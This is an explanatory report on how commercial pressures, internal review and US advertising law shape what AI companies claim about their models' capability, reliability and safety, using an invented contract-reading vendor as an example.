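# How marketing and sales shape what AI companies say about capability and safety

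## What AI companies claim, and why outsiders find it hard to check

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make claims about what their systems can do, how often those systems make mistakes and how much harm they could cause. Customers rely on these claims to choose products, investors to value companies, and regulators to decide whether to step in. The company making a claim holds most of the evidence for it. Outsiders can sometimes try the product, but they can seldom repeat the company's tests.

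### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a company called Tarnwick sells law firms an AI assistant for reading contracts. "Our new model scores 91% on a standard set of bar-exam questions" is a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do. Companies usually back such claims with a demonstration or with a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers use to compare models. "The assistant finds the termination clause in 99 contracts out of 100" is a reliability claim, a statement about how often the system is right or fails in use. "Outside experts tested the model, and it refuses to help forge documents" is a safety claim, a statement that a system, or the way the company tests and guards it, protects people from harm. If Tarnwick's chief executive says that tools like Tarnwick's could soon let criminals commit fraud faster than any court can deal with it, that is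 a risk warning, a company's public statement that its own or similar technology could do serious harm.

Each kind of claim needs different evidence. One properly run test can support the bar-exam score. The 99-in-100 figure means little until Tarnwick discloses which contracts it used, how it chose them and who checked the answers. The forgery claim is harder still to support, because testers can try a thousand requests and miss the one that works. The warning is a forecast, so nobody can check it when the executive makes it. People also disagree about whether such warnings work as honest disclosure or as promotion.

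People often take a claim about an AI model's capability as a claim about its reliability, but the evidence gives them little reason to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes a study of language models that researchers adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice. A buyer comparing benchmark scores would have seen almost no difference between these models and the more reliable versions.

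### Where the statements appear

Different audiences would see Tarnwick's 91% in different forms. The company would probably announce it in a launch post, the web article that accompanies a new model, next to the scores of rival products. The conditions of the test belong in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, limits and risks. System cards can be very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to more than two hundred pages, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how AI providers document the models they serve.

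An advertisement has room for a few words, perhaps "passes the bar exam". In an interview, the chief executive may go further and call the assistant as good as a junior lawyer, which turns a test score into a judgement about a job. Sales staff put the reliability figure in the sales deck, the slides they show to prospective customers, which outsiders rarely see. In the contract, the company may promise much less than it did in the slides, and may disclaim accuracy altogether. If Tarnwick wanted to sell shares to the public in the United States, it would also have to file a registration document called an S-1 with the securities regulator, in which its lawyers would list the ways the product might fail.

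A company can therefore be bold in one channel and cautious in another on the same day, about the same product. That matters to anyone judging a claim, because the caveat may exist and still never reach the person who relied on the headline. (Whether the result is deceptive in law depends partly on the overall impression an ordinary reader takes away.)

### Why the seller knows more than the buyer

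Economists' standard account of markets in which sellers know more than buyers comes from George Akerlof, who set it out in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. Owners of good cars then decline to sell, so the quality of the cars left on the market falls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this argument to the care companies take with AI: where outsiders cannot observe quality, the market under-rewards the companies that invest in it. Signals of quality help only if they are expensive to fake, which is true of an audit but not of a claim in a launch post.

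AI developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. Outsiders can hardly repeat the work, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so outsiders may be assessing a product that is already behind its maker's best system.

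*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that frontier companies, the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. A law firm that bought Tarnwick's assistant would need to test it on the firm's own contracts, with its own staff, but business customers rarely get the information from the developer that such a test requires. Independent researchers who probe a model can lose their access to it or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

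AI companies vary widely in how much they disclose. The Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged 41, down 17 points from the year before, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney scoring 14. Stricter criteria for several indicators may account for part of the drop, but they do not obviously explain why the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter.

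Even a thorough system card may not show whether the model a customer is using is the one the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall tried to check this at nine providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using only public documents and ordinary access. Seven of the nine published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the system that had been tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for instance, reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers connect to dated versions that the card does not link to those names. DeepSeek kept the same product name, "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Anthropic came closest to providing this confirmation by naming the exact version it had tested, although some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest across several internal versions.

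When testers can't confirm that a model is unchanged, the reason seems to be the company's choice more than a technical limit. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so a tester who records the code can later confirm that nothing has changed.

Contract terms can also make it harder for customers to test a company's claims. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine providers as restricting customers' benchmarking, but only Cohere's terms forbid it outright. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) bar customers from using the service to build competing products, in language that could be read to cover benchmarking. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so a different pair might have reached a different count. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause against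 building competing products, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

Outside testers can in principle check a company's claims on the buyer's behalf. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that a company's own statements may draw on deep inside knowledge but are less credible than statements from people without a conflict of interest. Until recently these testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, as Apollo Research complains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, what it calls employee-like access, and METR will publish its findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not simply publish the underlying information because some of it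 could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, including Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation that was to send six people for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), welcomed the pilot but also found it much more restrictive than promised. Apollo had secured the right to describe publicly the limits on its work, and by early December its head of research was complaining that OpenAI had confined the assessment to one part of one model's training. *OpenAI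 Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whether or not the complaint was accurate, OpenAI was still setting the terms of access.

### AI washing

The difficulty of checking companies' claims makes AI washing possible. AI washing means misleading the public about AI, usually by exaggerating what a product does or falsely claiming that it uses AI. The term copies "greenwashing", which means making false or misleading claims about a company's environmental record. Elsayed (2026) argues in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* that both practices exploit claims that outsiders struggle to verify, and she compares examples of each. A company that relabels a simple rule-following program as "AI-powered" resembles one that calls a product "100% eco-friendly" with no certification. Advertising a service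 as fully autonomous when people do part of the work is like calling a hybrid car "zero-emissions". An AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audit behind it is like a sustainability pledge from a company that changes nothing.

In nearly all of Elsayed's examples, the claim makes the product look better or more advanced. *AI-washing* (Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla, 2025) also covers understatement. It distinguishes "deceptive boasting", when a company claims to use AI that it does not use, from "deceptive denial", when a company hides or denies its use of AI. A company might deny using AI because many people distrust decisions made by algorithms, especially in fields such as health insurance.

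To find out how consumers judge the two, they ran an experiment with 401 American adults. Each participant imagined buying health insurance from an invented company that claimed either to use AI or not to use it. On the next screen the participant fell ill, received less cover than expected, and learned whether the company had in fact used AI to calculate that cover. Participants then rated the company from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The average ratings were these:

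| | The insurer did use AI | The insurer did not use AI |
|---|---|---|
| It had claimed to use AI | 2.49 (honest) | 2.44 (deceptive boasting) |
| It had claimed not to use AI | 2.12 (deceptive denial) | 3.39 (honest) |

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla compare honest and dishonest companies that made the same claim. Participants rated companies that falsely denied using AI far below those that truthfully said they didn't use it, and the gap was similar for willingness to renew the policy (1.95 against 3.06). Companies that exaggerated their use of AI were rated about the same as those that described it honestly. Participants also felt more betrayed by the false denial, and the researchers conclude that consumers punish companies for hiding AI but have come to expect exaggeration.

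The same averages give the opposite result if one compares companies that behaved alike and differed only in what they claimed. In that comparison, the false boast lowered the average score by about 0.95 points and the false denial by about 0.37. Neither comparison isolates dishonesty. In the researchers' version, the insurer that falsely denied using AI had also let AI calculate a disappointing payout, and participants may have disliked that in itself. In the other version, they may have disliked any insurer that advertised AI. The experiment shows fairly clearly that the insurer that was honest about not using AI scored highest, while the other three scored close together near the bottom of the scale. It tested one scenario in one industry, in which every customer had just had bad news, so it is weak evidence that boasting is harmless to a company.

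### The commercial pulls

Why would a company's wording drift from its evidence at all? Four pressures come up repeatedly.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer who delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Competition over launches also rewards a headline score that beats a rival's on launch day, and it gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret.

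A salesperson whose pay depends on signed contracts benefits from giving a confident answer about a product's accuracy, and someone else usually deals with the consequences if that answer is wrong. But Stanford CRFM found that developers selling mainly to businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest, possibly because corporate buyers ask harder questions.

Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla repeat an estimate from earlier commentary that start-ups that mention AI attract 15 to 50% more investment than those that do not. The estimate does not show that mentioning AI caused the difference, but a founder who believes it did has a motive to apply the term loosely.

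PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes how American state attorneys general now use long-standing consumer-protection and advertising laws against AI products. This enforcement has made fear of regulation or lawsuits harder to ignore. That fear makes companies more cautious, so Tarnwick's lawyers might change "99 contracts out of 100" to "high accuracy", or delete the sentence. But a company that fears new rules also has a reason to overstate how safe its product is.

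These pressures can therefore lead a company to exaggerate a claim, understate it or withhold it, and a single pressure can affect different statements by the same company in different ways. Withheld information is the hardest to detect, because customers can compare an inflated accuracy figure with the product's actual performance but cannot check a test result that the company never published. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers may also withhold details for security, so that criminals and hostile states cannot use them to break a system's safeguards. An outsider who finds a gap in a system card usually cannot tell whether the reason is commercial or security-related.

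## Who writes and approves a claim inside the company

People in several departments can change how an AI company presents a test score before the public reads it. Researchers run the test, marketing and communications staff write about it, lawyers check the text and executives decide whether to launch. The companies publish very little about how this works. The best first-hand evidence comes from their job advertisements, most of them undated, and from their safety frameworks, the published rules by which developers assess and limit severe risks from their models. A job advertisement shows what work a company wanted done, but not how much influence the person hired gained or who wins when a marketer and a researcher disagree about wording.

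### From the test result to the launch text

The researchers who run a test know its conditions best, and their scientific reputations depend on describing it correctly. Their most detailed account goes into the system card. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Operations, External Artifacts* describes the role of producing that document at each launch. The person hired collects drafts from dozens of researchers, keeps them to the launch schedule and turns their notes into "clear, scientific, non-marketing prose". Anthropic also wants this person to catch contradictory claims, including any between the card and the company's internal communications.

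In the same advertisement, Anthropic asks for consistency across all its safety documents, so that its "public safety story reads as one coherent account rather than several". Consistency keeps readers from finding two versions of one result, but it could also hide a real disagreement between research teams. Anthropic does ask the editor to "seek ground truth" when perspectives differ. Applicants must be able to "coordinate and influence without direct authority", so the editor can push back on a researcher's weak explanation but apparently can't overrule the researcher or delay the launch.

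Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a launch can go ahead without a system card or its equivalent. Fortune (2025) reported that Google made the model publicly available as a "preview" three weeks before it published a simplified, six-page model card. The company had already announced that the model beat competitors on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". The people responsible for the card either lacked the power to delay the release or chose not to use it.

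Product marketing staff decide how to present a product to potential buyers. OpenAI's *Product Marketing Lead, API Models & Research* role is for a senior marketer who would work alongside research teams, learn what the models can do and where they fail, and lead launches and demonstrations. The marketer would also work with the communications, safety, policy and legal teams to make sure technical claims are accurate. OpenAI wants this person to define success by customers' understanding, adoption and use of its API, the connection through which other companies build its models into their software. A marketer with those goals has reason to explain the product well but also to leave out limitations that would put customers off. OpenAI also expects the marketer to bring "customer and market insights" into research decisions, so commercial staff may influence what researchers study as well as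 how the company describes it.

Marketers can be responsible for safety claims too. OpenAI's *Product Marketing Manager, Research & Safety* assigns a marketer to "own safety and preparedness messaging for major research launches", in partnership with the research, safety, policy and communications teams. (Preparedness is OpenAI's term for its work on severe risks.) To "own" messaging means to have the main responsibility for producing it, though other people may still need to approve it.

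Communications staff deal with journalists and the wider public. In its job posting *Research Communications Manager, Safety*, OpenAI asks for someone who can explain safety research without "overstating impact, or creating unnecessary alarm". This restrains warnings as well as boasting, and a safety researcher and a communications manager may disagree about how much alarm a result deserves. OpenAI also wants the manager to align safety communications with "broader company goals", which gives the researcher some reason to worry that the company might settle such a disagreement in favor of those goals.

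Anthropic's job advertisements contain a similar mixture of promotional and editorial work. *Strategy and Messaging Communications Lead, Narrative* is for someone to write the main messages for model launches and find stories that "drive adoption of Claude and bolster Anthropic's corporate reputation". *Standards Editor* (2026) is for someone to edit announcements and research posts, mainly for accuracy, clarity and house style, and to run the publication process. *Executive Communications Writer* is for someone to help leaders convey the company's research position, its commitment to public benefit and its "market-leading commercial posture". A chief executive's remark in an interview may therefore have begun as a communications draft, although nobody can review an unscripted answer in advance.

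Outsiders can't easily tell where communications ends and marketing begins. OpenAI lists its *Communications Lead, Cyber* job under "Marketing" on its careers page, but describes the work as part of its communications team. That may reflect a reporting line or only the way the website sorts vacancies. Demand for such staff has grown. Marketing Brew, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had all advertised for people to shape public messages about responsible AI. In one advertisement, since removed, OpenAI sought someone to explain both its safety measures and "the uncertainties that remain", which many launch posts don't do well.

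Policy staff, who deal with governments, want a launch to fit what the company has been telling lawmakers. Several of these advertisements list policy staff among the teams the person hired must work with, without specifying whether they can block a claim. Sales staff want material that helps them close deals. OpenAI advertised for a product marketer to prepare sales staff's first-call slides and customer stories in "simple, accurate, and defensible" language. Anthropic's standard text on pay states that the range for sales roles includes commission or bonus targets. The marketer can control what is on the slides, but not what the salesperson adds in the meeting.

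### Who can stop a claim

In these documents, a lawyer has the clearest power to refuse a claim. OpenAI's job advertisement *Senior Counsel, Product (Marketing)* requires the lawyer to "review and approve marketing claims", campaign materials and product launch assets "in a practical, business-oriented way". The lawyer also advises on American, British and European advertising and consumer rules. Someone who approves claims can presumably refuse them, though the advertisement leaves open whether a marketing chief could appeal to a more senior executive.

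A lawyer can easily see that "never makes mistakes" will cause trouble. The lawyer is less likely to notice that researchers gave the company's model more attempts at each question than they gave its rivals, so legal review depends on what the researchers disclose inside the company. It is also unclear whether the lawyer sees system cards, research posts and executives' speeches, or only material the company classes as marketing.

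Executives make the final decision on release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets up a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff from several departments. The group reviews whether safeguards are strong enough and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's announcement of that version, the group can recommend anything from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

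This procedure governs whether OpenAI releases a model, not what OpenAI writes about it. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A claim that a model makes fewer factual errors than its predecessor could be badly wrong without causing harm near that scale. The procedure does affect one sort of claim. Once OpenAI's leaders, who make the final judgement and also run the business, accept that the safeguards are sufficient, the company can say so at launch.

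Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle disputes between safety-minded researchers and a more eager commercial team. His unnamed sources also said that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o for safety before its launch.

| Function | What it can stop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
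| Researchers and evaluators | They can correct a draft; a veto over the launch post is unknown | Job advertisements |
| System card editor at Anthropic | Can challenge a passage, without authority over those who wrote it | Job advertisement |
| Product marketing | Can leave a result out of the launch message | Inferred from job advertisements |
| Communications | Can reshape posts and briefings; power to hold back a paper is unknown | Job advertisements |
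| Policy | Other teams consult it; a veto is unknown | Job advertisements; anonymous sources on research publication |
| Legal | Approves marketing claims and launch materials at OpenAI | Job advertisement |
| Sales | Nothing known, but chooses its own words with customers | No public document found |
| Executives | The release itself | OpenAI's framework |

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

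The decision not to publish is the hardest part of this chain to see. In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to release research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four unnamed people told the magazine that the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the central passage of the report.

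One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and now works at METR. According to WIRED's sources, he had concluded that it was difficult to publish high-quality research at OpenAI, and he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED.

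After he left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote a Slack memo to staff, which WIRED obtained. Kwon argued that OpenAI should "build the solutions" as well as raise problems, and denied that it should avoid hard subjects. Because OpenAI puts AI into the world, he wrote, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". The quoted words could mean either that researchers should publish a worrying finding together with a proposal for dealing with it, or that the finding has to wait until somebody has a proposal. OpenAI told WIRED that it had only expanded the economic research team's scope.

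Commentators made the story stronger as they repeated it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that Cunningham wrote that the team was "pretty much" functioning as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* changed this to "propaganda arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* stayed closer to the reported message, in which Cunningham described a tension. Critics of AI companies also have a commercial interest in their headlines, so their wording needs the same checking as a launch post.

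OpenAI's reporting lines are better documented than its motives. The economists once worked in a group led by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who advised OpenAI's executives on how ready the company and the world were for very advanced AI. When Brundage left in October 2024, the team moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Gizmodo, again following WIRED, reported that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran political operative. By that account, the economists studying whether AI destroys jobs worked under the executive responsible for persuading governments about AI.

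Under Chatterji, the team published an estimate that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Landymore reports that another anonymous source, an economist who had worked with OpenAI, told WIRED that the company increasingly published work favourable to its own technology. A run of favourable studies could mean that OpenAI held back unfavourable ones or that its researchers mostly found good news. To tell which, an outsider would need a list of the studies the team began but never published, and neither Gizmodo nor Landymore identifies a particular study that OpenAI stopped.

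Brundage had raised the issue of publishing limits a year earlier, under his own name, in his farewell post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable for a company and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, but the limits had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake.

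His account is milder than the later allegations, and more useful for that reason. He describes a review process that grows as a company becomes famous, without anyone having to order suppression. But OpenAI's leaders had already shown that they were sensitive to research. Meyer recalls that Sam Altman berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, over a safety paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company.

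### Publication review at Google

Google's case shows more clearly what reviewers change, because journalists have seen papers before and after review. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) is a reprint of a Reuters investigation based on internal correspondence and interviews. In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up certain subjects. These included face analysis, the classification of people by race or political affiliation, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles, and bias in Google's own services. This added to an existing review for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets.

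Reuters described changes to three papers. The first concerned systems that recommend content, such as videos on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". A draft had listed concerns about disinformation and political polarisation, but the published version stated instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The authors also removed every reference to Google's products.

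In a paper on understanding foreign languages, researchers softened a remark about Google Translate's mistakes after company reviewers asked them to, according to a source. The third paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. The researchers exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers. Google let them publish the finding only after they removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law.

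The first case is more serious than the third because readers of the first paper got a reassurance in place of the warning. Readers of the third paper still learned what the models did, and a company can reasonably hesitate to let engineers give opinions on its legal liability. Margaret Mitchell, a senior Google scientist at the time, told Reuters that blocking suitable research on grounds unrelated to good peer review would amount to "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had said that month that Google was improving its review of papers because too many checks "can become cumbersome".

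He was responding to the departure of Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethics research team with Mitchell. Gebru said Google had fired her after she questioned an order not to publish a paper on the harms of AI that mimics human language, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean complained that the paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to address them, and Kwon wrote something similar at OpenAI five years later. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

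By 2025 the stated concern at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was competition. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes a Financial Times report from that April, which cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists and said the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting of research papers and more bureaucracy. Researchers needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the newspaper as saying that the delay applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google researchers had introduced the transformer,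 the design behind today's language models, in an openly published paper in 2017.

Delaying a paper to keep a technique from competitors slows down science, but it doesn't leave buyers of Google products less informed about them. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports a more troubling allegation, that DeepMind also blocked some papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with rival systems. If so, Google's published comparisons could each be accurate but misleading as a group, and checking the wording of individual papers would not catch this. The allegation rests on unnamed scientists cited by the Financial Times, and nobody has published a list of the blocked papers.

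### Arguments about central review

Companies have good reasons to review what their researchers write. A researcher who knows one experiment well may not know that a colleague has found a flaw in the benchmark, and a central editor can put the two in touch. Some findings are dangerous to publish in full. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, has described working out which information is too sensitive to share and who should handle it. A company is also legally responsible for many of its public statements, whichever employee drafted them, so someone needs to check them. Brundage's opinion that some constraints are reasonable deserves extra weight, since constraints were part of his reason for leaving.

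The objection to internal review is that the reviewers work for the company whose products the research may embarrass. They can ask for changes in tone as well as factual corrections, and they see far more drafts than outsiders do. When Google asked staff to consult public relations before starting on a topic, it created an opportunity to discourage a project before there was a draft for a journalist to compare with a published version. Research staff who object may leave, as Cunningham and Brundage did, and the company then loses the people most likely to object next time.

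Much of the disagreement is about the grounds on which a reviewer may refuse a paper. Mitchell would allow those that a good peer reviewer would accept. Google's managers and Kwon would add the company's responsibility for the technology and, in Google's case, for its reputation. A practical way to separate the two kinds of objection is to ask whether the reviewer would have raised the same one to a favourable paper with equally strong evidence. A reviewer could tell either paper's writers that "this comparison uses too few examples", but would have no need to request a positive tone in a paper that already praises the product. Applying this test requires a record of what reviewers asked for, which companies rarely publish.

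### Where the red team reports

Anthropic made publicity part of the testers' job for some of its most sensitive findings. A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. In *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, Goldman (2025) described the company's Frontier Red Team as about 15 researchers who tested models for risks in areas such as biology, hacking and autonomous action. The team belonged to Anthropic's policy division, under the co-founder Jack Clark, while the company's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leaders. Goldman reported that the equivalent teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind sat closer to technical security and research.

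Clark told Goldman that putting the team under policy was a "very intentional decision", because its evidence was meant to guide public debate as well as the company's own choices. He also expected the work to eventually lead to a "far larger market for AI systems than exists today", although he called safety insights the main purpose. Graham knew of no other team whose explicit task was to find and publicize these risks. The biography he supplied to a U.S. congressional committee (2025) mentions briefings for allied governments and "top global media", with features in *60 Minutes*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

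Jen Weedon, who teaches at Columbia University and studies red teaming, told Goldman that a team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She said Anthropic's arrangement probably gave it leverage in Washington and showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". The same logic applies to OpenAI's economists. A policy department that wants lawmakers to take AI risk seriously benefits from a frightening test result, while a global affairs department that wants them to welcome AI benefits from a reassuring study of jobs. A company's strategy can affect which results get the most attention even if neither team falsifies anything.

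The Frontier Red Team's assessments also led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and with filters that block some requests about weapons. Because these measures burden the company, the team's results are harder to dismiss as promotion. Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told Goldman that the real test would be whether Anthropic puts its business interests second when its policy team raises legitimate national security concerns. He thought nobody could know yet, partly because the company's leaders might have changed by then.

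In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, its economists and the researchers who study how people use AI into a new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads as head of public benefit. A separate public policy department, under Sarah Heck, handles the company's positions on issues such as export controls and transparency rules. Anthropic's economists therefore work in a different department from its lobbyists, which may already have been the case, whereas OpenAI's economists reportedly answered to its head of global affairs.

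Anthropic promises that the institute will report "candidly" on what it learns, and has been hiring analysts to "broadcast our work to the world". The institute is part of the company and depends on it for money, staff and access to unreleased models. Anthropic's announcement does not explain who would decide whether to publish a finding that the institute wanted to release and the sales or policy staff wanted to hold back.

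## The legal tests a claim must meet

Regulators, competitors and customers can challenge a company's published claims. The United States has few laws specific to statements about AI, so most challenges there rely on older rules against deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal enforcer, polices unfair and deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act.

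### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a policy statement that its officials still cite. A claim is deceptive if it states or omits something in a way that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The statement or omission must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim fooled anyone.

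A company can make a claim expressly or by implication. "Finds the termination clause in 99 contracts out of 100" is an express claim with a plain meaning. If Tarnwick, the invented seller of a contract-reading assistant, prints the assistant's bar-exam score beside a picture of an empty lawyer's chair, it may be implying that the assistant can do a lawyer's job. To decide what an advertisement implies, the FTC looks at the whole document, including how its phrases and images fit together. If that doesn't settle the question, the FTC looks for outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand the message.

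An omission breaks the rule only when it makes the company's other statements misleading. The FTC accepts that a company may leave out information that would have helped buyers. If Tarnwick advertised a general accuracy figure, it would have to disclose that it tested its assistant only on short contracts, but if it advertised no figure, it could stay silent. This is one reason the law rarely applies to the unpublished research described in the previous section. Under this rule, a company can generally withhold an unfavourable study unless doing so makes something it has published misleading.

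The reasonable consumer is an ordinary person, not an expert, and a company isn't responsible for every foolish misreading of its claims. The FTC quotes an example from an older decision: a baker who sells "Danish pastry" is not deceiving people who believe it all comes from Denmark. When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers an ordinary member of that group, so it would judge a drug advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. Lawyers reading Tarnwick's advertisement know a great deal about contracts and perhaps nothing about benchmarks. If they could reasonably take "passes the bar exam" to mean the entire exam, and Tarnwick tested only the multiple-choice part, Tarnwick is responsible for the false reading even though another reading is true.

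Materiality is easy to establish for most product claims. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, along with claims about a product's safety, cost, purpose or effectiveness. To illustrate the limit, Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that car buyers need to know the full price but not how the engine works. He added in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that privacy is often a secondary consideration for buyers, so statements about it may be less likely to be material.

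A company could make the same argument about some AI safety claims. A law firm cares whether Tarnwick's assistant leaks client files, but it may never ask whether the underlying model could help somebody make a biological weapon, because the people at risk would be strangers. A false statement about that risk might do great harm without affecting any purchase, so a test based on consumers' choices fits it badly.

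### Headlines and fine print

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the message an ordinary reader takes from the whole ad. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Small print does not necessarily correct a misleading statement either. If a deceptive claim first attracted the buyer, the company may have broken the law even if the buyer learned the truth before paying.

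Tarnwick might therefore get little protection from a caveat on page 140 of its system card, or from a contract that disclaims all accuracy after a salesperson has promised 99%. A qualification works best next to the claim, in words the reader will notice and understand. For example, claiming "91% on the multiple-choice section" protects Tarnwick better than claiming "passes the bar exam" and adding a footnote.

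### Evidence before publication

Advertisers also need substantiation, the evidence that supports an objective claim. According to the law firm Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a company must have a reasonable basis for a claim when it makes it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim, the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If the advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "independent tests show", the company must have at least that much.

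If Tarnwick advertises its 99% figure in March but runs its first proper test in June, it had no basis for the claim in March, even if the test confirms the figure. A company is in a worse position if its evidence contradicts the claim. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for its tool for detecting AI-written text when its own tests had found 53.2% on non-academic writing.

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. It needs no evidence, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. The FTC takes a similar view of claims about taste or feel, and of honestly held opinions if consumers understand where they come from. But when a seller of television antennas argued that the phrase "electronic miracle" was puffery, the FTC disagreed, because the surrounding claims were so exaggerated that the phrase would add to the impression of a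 superior antenna.

Tarnwick's lawyers could argue that "Our assistant is the most reliable on the market" is puffery, which needs no proof, because the sentence names no task, rival or measure of reliability. The argument is shaky, since a buyer could reasonably take "reliable" to mean that the assistant makes fewer mistakes. Each rewording below makes the claim easier to test, and so more likely to need proof.

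| Wording | Likely treatment | Evidence Tarnwick should hold |
|---|---|---|
| "Our assistant is the most reliable on the market" | Arguably puffery if it stands alone | None if it is puffery; a comparison with the main rivals if it is not |
| "The most reliable assistant for reading contracts" | Probably a factual comparison, because it names the task | Error rates for Tarnwick and its main rivals on typical contracts |
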